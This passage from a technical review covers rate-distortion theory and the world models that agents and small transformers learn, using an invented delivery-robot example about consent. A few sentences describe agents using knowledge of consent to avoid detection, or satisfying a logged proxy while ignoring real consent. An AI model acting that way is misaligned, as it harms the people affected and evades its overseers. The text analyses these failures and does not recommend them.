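where $\mathcal{T}_{\pi}$ looks ahead in the true environment, $\widetilde{\mathcal{T}}_{\pi}$ looks ahead in the simpler one, and "sup" picks out the largest value. The distortion is thus the worst squared error across all the policies, functions and states considered. With zero distortion allowed, the simpler environment has to be value equivalent to the true one. As the allowance grows, the agent needs fewer bits.

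Arumugam and Van Roy illustrate this with an agent that plays many games at once, where each action counts in all of them. The first game pays at most 1 per step, the second at most 1/2, the third at most 1/3, and so on. A standard learning method would try to learn every game fully. An agent with limited capacity should learn the first few and ignore the rest, because the first few are worth more per bit learned. Their algorithm finds the cut-off from the agent's beliefs and capacity, so nobody has to mark the important games in advance.

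For an agent that can acquire and retain $R$ bits, they proved that the expected total regret over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps is at most

$$\sqrt{\bar{\Gamma} K R} + 2KH\sqrt{D(R)}$$

The first part is the regret from learning the simplified environment, and the second is the regret from having simplified it. $\bar{\Gamma}$ limits how much squared regret the agent incurs for each bit it learns. If the number of episodes quadruples, the first part doubles and the second quadruples, so a larger model is more worthwhile the longer the agent will use it. The proof assumes that a single $\bar{\Gamma}$ holds for all episodes, which Arumugam and Van Roy did not establish in general. They also left open how to run the algorithm in large environments.

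Their distortion function takes the worst error in any state, so a mistake in a state that comes up once a year counts as much as one in a state that comes up every minute. Ordinary training reduces an average instead. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) uses both kinds of measure. Its performance guarantee depends on the worst state, but worst-case distances often take a great deal of computation, so Rosas builds the simplified environment by minimising an average over the states and actions in a chosen distribution, such as the agent's past experience. An average can still limit the worst case under certain conditions.

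Rosas also proved that the error in an agent's estimate of the best achievable value is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\text{learning error} + \text{abstraction error}\right)$$

The abstraction error comes from simplifying the problem, and the learning error comes from not yet having solved the simplified version. He concludes that an agent should start with a coarse version of its task and refine it once the learning error has fallen below the abstraction error. In small test environments, this rule gave near-optimal performance with substantial compression. On this account, even an efficient learner with plenty of capacity would ignore fine distinctions at first, so learning coarse features early doesn't show whether a network is short of capacity.

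### An invented example: four distinctions and seven bits

This example and its numbers are invented. An office delivery robot can learn to make four distinctions: which object it is carrying, which route is open, whether an object's owner has consented to the move, and what colour the walls are. The frequency is the share of deliveries in which a robot that ignores the distinction makes a mistake. The expected loss per delivery is the frequency times the reward lost per mistake. The bits are the storage each distinction takes up.

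| Distinction | Frequency | Reward lost per mistake | Expected loss per delivery | Storage in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object identity | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 4 |
| Route | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Consent | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Wall colour | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 3 |

With 7 bits of storage, the best choice is to keep object identity and consent, which together take 6 bits and prevent a loss of 2.0 units per delivery. Identity and route would use all 7 bits and prevent a loss of only 1.3. Wall colour is the worst use of storage, even though it matters in nine out of ten deliveries. Consent comes up rarely, but the reward reflects all the harm of ignoring it, and it is worth more per bit than anything else on the list.

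Now suppose the reward reflects only 1% of the harm, perhaps because most people whose things go missing never complain. A mistake about consent then reduces the robot's reward by 10 units instead of 1,000, and the expected loss falls to 0.01 per delivery. Identity and consent together are now worth 1.01, so identity and route become the best choice. At 7 bits, keeping consent yields more reward than keeping route only if the reward reflects more than 30% of the harm.

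This underweighting is hard to see from the robot's score. A robot that represents neither consent nor wall colour loses only 0.019 units of measured reward per delivery, so it appears to work almost perfectly. But ignoring consent still does 1.0 unit of actual harm per delivery.

More capacity solves the problem in this case, because with 9 bits the robot can store identity, route and consent, which are together worth 1.31 units of measured reward. The theory therefore predicts that a large enough network will represent a rare distinction that the measured reward undervalues, and that many smaller networks will not.

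Adding capacity can make the robot drop a distinction it had kept. When consent is underweighted, the best choice at 6 bits is to keep identity and consent, because route doesn't fit alongside identity. At 7 bits route fits and replaces consent, which returns at 9 bits. These reversals happen because the robot must keep each distinction whole or drop it. They don't happen if the robot has a fixed penalty for each bit instead of a fixed budget, since it then keeps every distinction that reduces expected loss per bit by more than the penalty. As the penalty falls, the robot would add identity at 0.25 units per bit, route at 0.1, underweighted consent at 0.005 and wall colour at 0.003. An experimenter who trained networks of only two sizes could mistake a reversal for evidence against the theory.

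If the reward leaves out the harm entirely, representing consent is worth nothing to the robot, and an optimal learner never gives up anything for it. Extra capacity doesn't change this. With 10 bits, the robot should add wall colour, which is worth less than a hundredth of a unit, but it still has no reason to add consent.

A different distortion function would protect consent even when the loss assigned to consent mistakes is too low. If the robot minimised its largest possible loss from a single mistake, much as Arumugam and Van Roy's function takes the worst error in any state, it would keep consent and identity with 7 bits. This is because a consent mistake would still lose 10 units, compared with 2 for identity and 1 for route. Even this measure would not protect a distinction if mistakes about it were assigned zero loss.

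These calculations all assume the learner already knows the frequencies and losses, but a robot that learns only from reward may not know them. A later section explains a theorem that sets a threshold for how rare a fact can be and still be learned.

### When capacity is spare

Suppose the robot has 12 bits and its score doesn't depend on consent. Identity, route and wall colour take up 10 bits, which leaves exactly enough room to store consent without dropping anything else. A robot that stores it and a robot that doesn't get the same score, so both are optimal, and the theory doesn't predict which one training will produce. Grimm and colleagues made the same point about value-equivalent models, which are all equally good for planning, so designers can use other criteria to choose between them.

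Whether a trained network represents consent in this case depends on its starting point and the path of training, not on reward. If the network understood consent before the robot was trained on deliveries, it may keep representing consent because nothing removes the information. If it didn't, nothing in the reward leads it to learn about consent. Learning dynamics can therefore make a prediction here, while resource rationality can't.

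Even a tiny cost of storage breaks the tie. Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, describe an agent that maximises

$$\mathcal{U} - \lambda C$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is expected utility, $C$ is the number of bits that pass from the agent's beliefs to its actions, and $\lambda$ is the price of each. If storage has a price of the same kind, any $\lambda$ above zero makes it optimal to drop an unpriced distinction, and at $\lambda = 0$ the tie remains.

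It is unclear whether ordinary training penalises information in this way. Weight decay penalises large parameters, but a small weight can still carry a lot of information in its digits, as Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*. Their complexity measure treats 0.1 as simple because it is 1/10, and the smaller number 0.02234 as complex because it is 1,117/50,000, yet weight decay penalises 0.1 more. A network trained with weight decay may therefore be under some pressure to discard consent, but nobody can calculate the penalty per bit from the strength of the decay alone.

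A distinction that doesn't affect the reward may also survive because it is useful for something else. Suppose the robot's network has to predict what people will do next as well as earn reward. People who didn't agree to have their things moved are more likely to come after the robot, so consent now helps prediction. If the improvement is worth 0.02 units per delivery, another invented number, consent is worth 0.01 units per bit. This is more than wall colour is worth, so a robot with 9 bits should keep consent even though the reward still doesn't depend on it.

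Value equivalence leads to the same conclusion in general form, because each new thing a model has to predict can only reduce what it may safely ignore. Arumugam and Van Roy proved the corresponding result for agents with limited capacity. When an agent has fewer policies and functions to get right, it needs no more bits, and often fewer, for the same allowed distortion. During pretraining, a language model has to predict text of every kind, and much of that text depends on who agreed to what. Later training on a narrow set of office tasks requires far less of the model, and if only those tasks mattered, the best compressed model could leave out much more.

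Information that the robot keeps because it helps with prediction may not affect its behaviour, since the reward still gives the robot no reason to use that information when choosing what to do.

### The best solution and the one that training finds

All the results so far describe the best solution for a given capacity. Arumugam, Ho and colleagues observe that defining this solution leaves open how hard it is to find. For small problems, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm reliably converges to the best encoding for a fixed set of codes. It alternates between updating the encoding and updating how often each code occurs. When the codes also have to be chosen, as in a network that learns its own features, there is generally no unique solution.

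Even a method with this guarantee can stop too soon. Arumugam, Ho and colleagues simulated an agent choosing among three actions, with expected rewards of −1, 0 and 1. With a moderate penalty per unit of information, the agent always took the best action. With a very high penalty, it chose almost at random. But taking the same action every time requires no information about the situation, so an agent that can use none should still pick the action that is best on average, as Leibfried and Braun (2016) show in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Feedforward Neural Networks*. The simulated agent probably chose almost at random because the algorithm started from equal probabilities and stopped before it finished. At the highest penalty in the simulation, doubling the odds of the best action over the second-best takes about 7,000 steps. An observer who assumed that the agent was optimal would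 have attributed its near-random choices to the penalty alone and missed that the search was unfinished.

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm is impractical for large networks because it must store a separate strategy for every situation. Leibfried and Braun instead added a penalty for using information to a network's training objective and used gradient ascent, which improves the parameters in small steps. On a standard test of recognising handwritten digits, this prevented the network from overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the training examples at the expense of new ones. The results were competitive with other methods of preventing overfitting, but gradient ascent is not guaranteed to find the best solution.

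A more direct test is to start a network at a perfect solution and see whether training keeps it there. Abudy, Well and colleagues did this with small networks that predict the next symbol in artificial languages, such as strings of correctly matched parentheses. They compared the usual objectives with minimum description length, which adds the number of bits needed to describe the network to the number needed to encode the training data using it. This objective penalizes all the information the network stores.

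The first comparison used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to networks and keeps the ones that score best. On the parentheses task, the network selected by description length ended within 0.1% of the best possible test loss. Networks selected with the two standard weight penalties ended 7.5% and 10.7% above it, and those selected with no penalty ended 15.1% above it. These differences came from the objective, since the search method was the same each time.

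On a harder task that mixed parentheses and brackets, penalizing description length also made the solution slightly worse. The researchers started the search with a perfect network that took 579 bits to describe. The search replaced it with one that took 327 bits but needed about 9 more bits to encode the training data and had a test loss 2.0% above the optimum. This trade is consistent with rate-distortion theory, because accepting slightly lower accuracy saved far more bits in describing the network than it added in encoding the data.

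Abudy and colleagues then took networks that solved three of the languages perfectly and trained them further by gradient descent. They could not include description length in the training objective, because gradient descent requires an objective that changes smoothly with the parameters. With either standard penalty, or none, the networks drifted away from the perfect solution and did worse on new strings. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) had already found the reason for one simple language, which is that the correct solution is not an optimum of the usual objectives. A network trained on a limited sample can lower its training loss further by fitting chance patterns in that sample.

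These networks were tiny and their languages artificial, so the size of the effect may be very different in a large model. But the experiments show another way an agent could lose track of consent. If the training sample contains few cases where consent matters, further training can lower the loss on that sample while moving the network away from a solution that handled consent correctly. This can happen even if the network has spare capacity and more valuable features haven't displaced consent.

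## What trained agents and sequence models know of their world

The theory in the previous section derives, from a task, what a model of the environment has to contain. Researchers have also reasoned in the opposite direction, from how well an agent performs to what it must have learned. Others have looked inside trained networks to see which parts of their world the networks represent.

A world model is information inside a system about how its environment is arranged and changes, sufficient to predict that environment in some respects. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes a model as capturing only the properties relevant to its purpose. *MetaOthello* (2026) notes that researchers use the term both for information about the current state of the world, such as the positions of pieces in a game, and for predictions of what each action will lead to.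 The theorems below concern the consequences of actions, while most of the experiments test for information about the current state.

### Why competent agents need a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and that the agent always sees the true state and can get from any state to any other. Taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness.

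A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the filing room and then handing over a folder, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth $n$ is the number of steps in the longest sequence. If the failure rate $\delta$ is 0.1, the agent's chance of achieving any goal of depth up to $n$ is at least 90% of the best achievable chance for that goal.

Richens and colleagues showed how to calculate an estimate of each probability $p$ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

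$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an event with a probability of one half and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 when goals have 101 steps and 0.0075 when they have 10,001. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 can be off by up to 0.22 at 101 steps, but at 901 steps its error is again at most 0.075. Even weak competence at very long goals therefore requires an accurate model, so a network too small to hold one can't be competent at such goals.

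The proof works by offering the agent bets. To find out how often a colleague answers the office agent's messages, researchers could ask the agent to send 100 messages and let its first action commit it to one of two goals, that at most $r$ messages receive an answer or that more than $r$ do. A competent agent will usually bet on more than $r$ when $r$ is 0, and has to bet on at most $r$ when $r$ is 100. In between, it switches at about the median number of answers, so a switch at 30 implies that the colleague answers about 30% of the time. A less competent agent may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise.

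The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents. If every goal must be met immediately after the first action, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues constructed a short-sighted agent that is optimal whatever value a transition probability takes, so that value cannot be inferred from the agent's choices.

They also tested their method on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions, in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents became able to handle longer goals, as the bound does.

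The guarantee is weak for rare events. Suppose an owner objects to one file move in ten thousand. For an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 and goals of 101 steps, the estimate of that probability can be off by about 15 times its true value. The theorem guarantees that the agent can tell rare objections from impossible ones only if its goals have more than about 22,000 steps. Richens and colleagues conclude that imperfect agents may need to model only the more common transitions. The calculation doesn't account for what is at stake, because it counts each goal only as a success or a failure.

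### Which features an agent has to model

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. With a higher failure rate, an agent could choose between the two bets by tossing a coin every time, and we could learn nothing from its choices. Below one half, the error still shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, although the bound is looser.

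Cifuentes also proved the result for agents that see only part of their environment. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals in the proof have no time limit and an agent that wanders at random eventually reaches any state. The agent needs knowledge only for its first action, when it decides which bet it is more likely to win. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for delay might make the result false.

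The result also depends on defining goals by the true state of the world. If goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent may not need to know the true transition probabilities. For example, an office agent whose goal is to obtain a log entry saying the owner agreed may not need to know whether the owner did.

Real agents are usually competent at only some things. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) proved a version of the theorem for agents that are competent with a limited set of actions in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*. Such an agent must have a partial world model covering those actions in the states where they work. This limits which actions the agent has to model, but not which features of their outcomes it has to model, because the tasks in the proof can still refer to any state.

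None of these theorems determines what an agent must know when all its goals concern one part of the world, such as where files are. Value equivalence is the condition for a model to be good enough for planning. By that standard, such an agent's model can leave out whether the files' owners consent, unless their consent affects where the files end up, perhaps because owners who object move them back.

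An agent can know about consent without caring about it. The agents in the theorem take any goal as an input, so knowing when people object could help an agent obtain consent or avoid detection when it acts without it. Richens and colleagues also point out that their proof shows that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

### Board positions and beliefs

Early evidence that sequence models learn about a world they are never shown came from Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip their opponent's. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next move without giving it any information about the rules or the board. The network had eight layers and learned from 20 million lists of moves, according to *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared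 Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026).

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes recovered the full board from the network's activity. When the researchers edited this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. The original probes were complex enough that they might have computed the board themselves. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that simpler, linear probes succeed if they label each disc as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) adds that some of the edited boards could never arise in ordinary play. The network therefore uses its internal board to choose moves and is not just recalling familiar games.

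The Othello board seems worth representing even for small networks. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites work that found linear representations of the board in a single-layer transformer, and stronger ones in deeper networks.

Other tests suggest that the representation omits some details. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) took networks that had learned to predict Othello moves and trained them further to output the board. The predicted board was often wrong but frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true one. The researchers also gave boards arbitrary labels and trained the networks on small samples of the labeled boards. The networks were more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both.

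For a transformer, these missing details may be irrelevant to the training objective, as resource rationality predicts. Two boards that allow the same legal moves now may allow different ones later, but a transformer can look back at every earlier move at each prediction, so it doesn't have to represent the difference in advance. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in recurrent networks, which have to carry forward whatever they will need later. The details were relevant for those networks, so either the networks lacked them anyway or the further training failed to use them.

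Sequence models can also represent uncertainty about a world. A hidden Markov process moves between states that an observer can't see and emits a symbol at each move. An ideal observer can use the symbols so far to calculate the probability of each hidden state. This set of probabilities is called a belief state. With three hidden states, every possible belief state is a point in a triangle.

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) tested this by training a transformer to predict the next symbol from a three-state process called Mess3. The process's belief states form a fractal inside the triangle, and nearly the same fractal appeared in a two-dimensional subspace of the transformer's activations. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that the same geometry appears in recurrent networks.

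A belief state summarises everything in the past that helps predict the future, so these networks represented everything relevant. Resource rationality also implies that a network short of capacity should discard whatever doesn't affect the belief, such as which of two equivalent sequences of symbols it saw. Finding the fractal doesn't test whether the networks discarded such details, and a three-state process puts little pressure on capacity.

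### What MuZero's model gets wrong

MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing agent, plans with a model that predicts rewards, values and the agent's own actions, but not the next screen. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) trained 30 agents on each of two control tasks (balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft) and 20 on the video game Breakout. The study then fed sequences of actions to each agent's model and compared the predicted rewards with those from the real environment.

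The model became less accurate as actions differed more from the agent's usual behaviour. It was generally not accurate enough to evaluate unfamiliar policies, which limited how much the agent could improve by planning. The agent partly avoided this problem because its search favoured actions it already rated highly, and the model was more accurate for those.

The missing accuracy mostly didn't affect the training objective, since MuZero's training compares the model only with what happened when the agent acted. But it mattered for planning, which is meant to find something better than the agent's current behaviour. An agent can therefore use its capacity well for its training objective and still have a poor model for its designers' purpose. However, He and colleagues did not vary the model's size, and the model had seen little data about unfamiliar actions, so a lack of experience could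 explain the errors without any shortage of capacity.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether transformers could learn a street map from directions. They trained the transformers to predict the next turn in rides through Manhattan, whose map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The data for each ride gave the origin, the destination and every turn in between. Some transformers learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes calculated after randomly altering street lengths, and some from random walks.

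All the networks almost always predicted a legal turn. The one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. But the networks often allowed different continuations for two routes that ended at the same intersection, when they should have allowed the same ones. The network trained on random walks scored 0.50 on this test and the one trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, where 1 is perfect.

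Vafa and colleagues tested how the networks handled detours by replacing 10% of turns with the legal turn to which each network gave the lowest probability. The network trained on shortest routes then completed only 6% of rides without an illegal turn, while the one trained on random walks completed at least 99%. But the map they reconstructed from the random-walk network's routes contained physically impossible streets, and they concluded that even this network was far from having learned the true map.

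In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the random-walk network after all. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from the network's activity with at least 90% accuracy. When they edited the activity to place the taxi at a different intersection, the network usually chose the right turn for the new position. Another part of the activity encoded the direction of the destination. Removing that information left the network's turns legal but made it much worse at reaching distant destinations.

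The network's errors came from losing track of the taxi's position. It stores intersections as overlapping patterns, so when the signal for the true position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can dominate and cause an illegal turn. This happened mostly when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. These situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test. Strengthening the signal for the true position raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

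So the detail that seemed to be missing was relevant and present, but the network didn't use it reliably in situations that were rare in training. An agent could fail in the same way over consent if its accurate information about consent stopped guiding its behaviour in an unusual case.

The overlap between patterns looks efficient, because intersections that allow the same turns tend to have similar patterns, so confusing them often does no harm. Rate-distortion theory would predict a code like this, which is precise where errors matter. But insufficient width doesn't explain the network's mistakes. Beckmann and colleagues also examined a network with layers less than a quarter as wide. It represented intersections just as accurately, and its information about streets was only slightly less accurate. It also handled detours better, succeeding on 77.5% of rides in the hardest test, against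 63.1% for the wider network.

The networks trained on shortest routes had poor maps. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections to the same standard in one network and 17.1% in the other. Much of the missing detail was irrelevant to training, since a taxi that always follows an efficient route never has to recover from a detour. Leaving out such detail agrees with resource rationality, but scarce capacity was not the reason, because a network with the same design and size as the one that scored 17.1% learned an accurate map from random walks. When a network has capacity to spare, the theory is consistent with either keeping irrelevant detail or leaving it out. The amount of data may also have contributed to the poor maps, because the random walks contained nearly three times as many tokens as the altered shortest routes.

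During training on random walks, one network learned which turns were legal and which way the destination lay before it could reliably tell individual intersections apart. If training had stopped early, the network would have had a coarse map whether or not it had the capacity for a better one.

### Planetary orbits

Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts planetary orbits would learn the law of gravity. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets circling a sun and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions.

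The researchers then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet. Its predictions were poor even after it had seen 1% of the true forces in our solar system, though a few examples should have been enough if it had learned Newton's law. They also trained it on force strengths from 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. The formula made no physical sense, and it differed for each of five samples of solar systems. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law.

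Some of what this test required was irrelevant to predicting positions. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, although the force on the planet is proportional to that mass. Johannes Kepler's laws also allow a network to predict an orbit without Newton's law or any calculation of forces, by working out the ellipse from past positions and continuing it. However, one law for every solar system describes the data very compactly, so a theorist who counted only storage might have predicted that the network would learn it. Resource rationality makes a definite prediction here only if the analyst specifies in advance which resource is scarce.

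In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found only a rough map of space in the original network's internal code for coordinates. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so it had to learn from scratch which tokens stood for neighbouring positions. The best linear reading of each coordinate from this code had an $R^2$ of about 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. Irrelevance explains this flaw less well, because a planet's motion depends on its distance from the sun, which is hard to calculate from a poor map. The network may have held a better map in a form that a linear reading can't detect, since its predictions were so accurate.

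In simpler experiments with waves, the map improved when the network had more data or fewer tokens to learn. Increasing the code for each token beyond about eight numbers hardly helped. These results suggest that the map was limited by too little data for each token rather than too little capacity.

Limiting the networks' view of the past changed the kind of solution they learned. Liu and colleagues gave the networks continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. With a long record of past positions, the networks fitted ellipses, as Kepler did. With only the most recent positions, they learned to represent Newtonian forces. Newton's laws can predict the next position from the last two, whereas fitting an ellipse takes a longer record. The change therefore makes sense as an adaptation to a tighter limit on information, but Liu and colleagues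 described it as surprising and had not derived it from a theory of limited resources.

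## When small transformers memorise and when they generalise

A language model can often learn a task from examples in its prompt, without changing its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it can work in two ways. Suppose developers train the office agent in 50 offices, each with its own rules about sharing files. When the agent reads a new message thread, it could identify which of the 50 offices the thread comes from and apply that office's rules, or it could infer the rules from how people in the thread behave. Both strategies work in the 50 offices, but only the second works in an office with new rules.

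Wurgaft and colleagues used rational analysis to predict which strategy a small transformer will use and when it will switch. Unlike the change of strategy in the planetary-orbit experiments, this switch follows from a theory that gives numerical predictions.

### Three tasks and two strategies

Wurgaft and colleagues trained each network on a fixed number of tasks, $D$, which they call the task diversity. It ranged from 4 to 4,096. They used three kinds of task:

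- **Balls and urns.** Each task is an urn with its own proportions of several types of ball. The network sees a sequence of balls from one urn and predicts the next ball.
- **Linear regression.** Each task is a list of weights. The network sees pairs of inputs and outputs, where the output is a weighted sum of the input's numbers plus some noise, and predicts the output for a new input.
- **Classification.** Each task is an item with a label of 0 or 1. The network sees noisy copies of several items with their labels, then predicts the label of another noisy copy of one of them.

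Each kind of task has two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor has a list of the $D$ training tasks and averages their predictions, weighted by how likely each task is to have produced the sequence. The generalising predictor treats the task as a draw from the broad distribution that the training tasks came from. For urns, if $n_k$ of the $C$ balls so far are of type $k$ and there are $m$ types, it gives the next ball a probability of $(n_k+1)/(C+m)$ of being type $k$.

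Suppose the training urns were either 20% or 80% red, and six of the first ten balls are red. The memorising predictor assigns a 94% probability to the 80% urn and gives the next ball a 76% chance of being red. The generalising predictor gives it 58%. If the balls come from a new urn that is 60% red, more evidence makes the memorising predictor worse, because after 60 red balls in 100 it assigns almost all the probability to the 80% urn.

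*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) calls this predictor "specialised" rather than "memorising" because it stores the urns, not the training sequences, and works well on new sequences from familiar urns.

No predictor has a lower average loss on the training tasks than one that memorises them, so it is puzzling that networks ever learn to generalise. Allan Raventós and colleagues found that transformers trained on regression generalise once there are enough training tasks. Aaditya Singh and colleagues found that some networks generalise at first but lose the ability with further training, a pattern called transient generalisation.

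### The trade-off between loss and complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as a Bayesian comparison between the memorising predictor $M$ and the generalising predictor $G$. By Bayes' rule, the log odds of $M$ after training data $S$ are

$$\eta = \log\frac{P(S|M)}{P(S|G)} + \log\frac{P(M)}{P(G)}$$

The first term is the evidence from the data. A predictor's loss is the negative log of the probability it gives to the data, so each sequence adds the difference in loss, $L_G - L_M$, to the evidence. A perfect Bayesian learner would gain this full amount from every sequence, but networks learn more slowly. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that after $N$ training steps a network's loss is $A/N^{\alpha}$ above its final value, where $A$ is a constant. Adding this up over $N$ steps gives a total proportional to $N^{1-\alpha}$, so they replace the number of sequences with $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$.

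The second term is the bias towards simple solutions before any data arrive. The researchers set the prior probability of a predictor $Q$ in proportion to $2^{-K(Q)^{\beta}}$, where $K(Q)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that implements it. That length can't be computed exactly, so they estimated it by writing each predictor as a Python program, adding any table of tasks it needs, compressing the result with four standard file compressors and taking the size of the smallest file.

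Putting the two terms together gives

$$\eta(N,D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,(L_G - L_M) - \ln 2\,\left(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\right)$$

$K_M$ and $K_G$ are the two estimated program lengths, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fitted. A higher $\alpha$ means that later training adds less evidence. At $\alpha = 0.5$, four times as much training gives twice the evidence. $\beta$ sets how heavily extra bits of complexity count, and $\gamma$ sets the overall weight of the evidence. In the derivation, $\gamma$ depends on a predictor's loss, but in the fit it is a constant.

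The network's predicted output is a mixture of the two predictors. The memorising predictor, $M$, has weight $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$, which is 50% at $\eta = 0$ and 95% at $\eta = 3$.

Early in training there is little evidence, so differences in complexity matter more than differences in loss, and the network generalises. As evidence accumulates, the memorising predictor's lower loss outweighs its greater complexity, and the network starts to memorise. Training on more tasks delays this change because the memorising predictor needs a longer table, and because its advantage in loss shrinks as the training tasks come to resemble the full range of possible tasks.

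### How well the formula predicts

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on 72 maps. Each map covers one combination of network width, sequence length and task size, and records the network's behaviour throughout 11 training runs. They fitted the formula's three numbers to 80% of the points in each map and kept the rest for testing. Across the maps, the formula's predictions had an average $R^2$ of 0.97 with the networks' outputs in regression, an agreement of 0.92 in classification and a rank correlation of 0.97 for urns. An earlier method, which fits the mixture separately at each point, would have needed more than 900 numbers for many of the maps. Leaving out any of the three fitted numbers made the predictions worse.

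The fit is impressive, but the held-out points came from the same grid as the fitted ones, so they mostly test whether the formula can interpolate. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) cautions that a good average loss alone does not establish that a network behaves like a Bayesian predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the predictions themselves, but only on sequences from training tasks. They have not yet modelled behaviour on new tasks, where the choice of strategy matters most.

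The formula also makes predictions about the course of training. Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the number of steps at which the network should switch from generalising to memorising:

$$N^{\star} = \left[\frac{\ln 2\,(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta})}{\gamma\,(L_G - L_M)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.5, doubling the complexity penalty makes the switch take four times as long. If the advantage in loss also halves, the switch takes sixteen times as long. The time to the switch should therefore grow faster than task diversity.

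Wurgaft and colleagues checked this with urns. They trained networks for 100,000 steps with up to 128 urns, 2 million steps with 256 and 10 million with 512. The time did grow faster than linearly with the number of urns. The predictions were accurate except at the last two observed switches, when the networks moved towards memorising more slowly than predicted. They also confirmed that behaviour changes fastest near the predicted switch, and that the shift towards memorising follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against $N^{1-\alpha}$.

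### Wider networks memorise more

Networks with wider layers memorised at task diversities where narrower ones generalised. In the fitted formula, $\beta$ fell exponentially with width, and even a small fall can make the switch come much earlier. For example, if the memorising program takes 10,000 bits and the generalising one 2,500, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 cuts the difference $K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}$ from 50 to 17. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and nothing else changes, the switch then comes after about a ninth as much training.

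A resource-rational explanation is that a table of tasks takes up a smaller share of a wider network, so storing it displaces less. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that larger models may penalise complexity less and so memorise more. The direction of the effect is consistent with resource rationality, but its size was estimated by fitting to the data. Another possible explanation is that a wider network learns the table faster. Developers also usually train larger models on more varied data, which works against memorisation, so the result doesn't imply that the largest language models rely more on memorised tasks than small ones.

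### Where the formula needs help

File size is a questionable measure of what is complex for a transformer. In three classification maps, networks memorised small sets of items although the two predictors had similar losses and file sizes. The formula could not explain this, so Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalising program by five in those maps. They take this as a sign that memorising a few items is much easier for a transformer than copying a label from the context. Their interpretation is plausible, but they made the correction after seeing the networks' behaviour.

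The formula also predicts that a network will eventually memorise completely if doing so lowers its loss. With a constant learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter change, many networks stopped partway. Reducing the rate over time sometimes solved this. In regression, it worked when the rate had first risen to its peak over 500 steps, but not when the rise had taken 5,000. The schedule doesn't affect either predictor's loss or complexity, so the difference has to come from learning dynamics.

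The theory allows only two strategies, and it leaves out the start of training, when networks resemble neither. The networks were also tiny, with internal activity of 64 numbers per position and, in the urn networks, a single layer. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applied a related Bayesian model to large language models. The Bayesian model predicted that a language model's adoption of a persona would follow an S-shaped curve as examples were added to the prompt, and that directly altering the language model's activity would shift the curve. Experiments in five domains supported both predictions, but they tested how a trained model responds to its prompt, not whether its training had traded loss against complexity.

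### Measuring complexity inside the network

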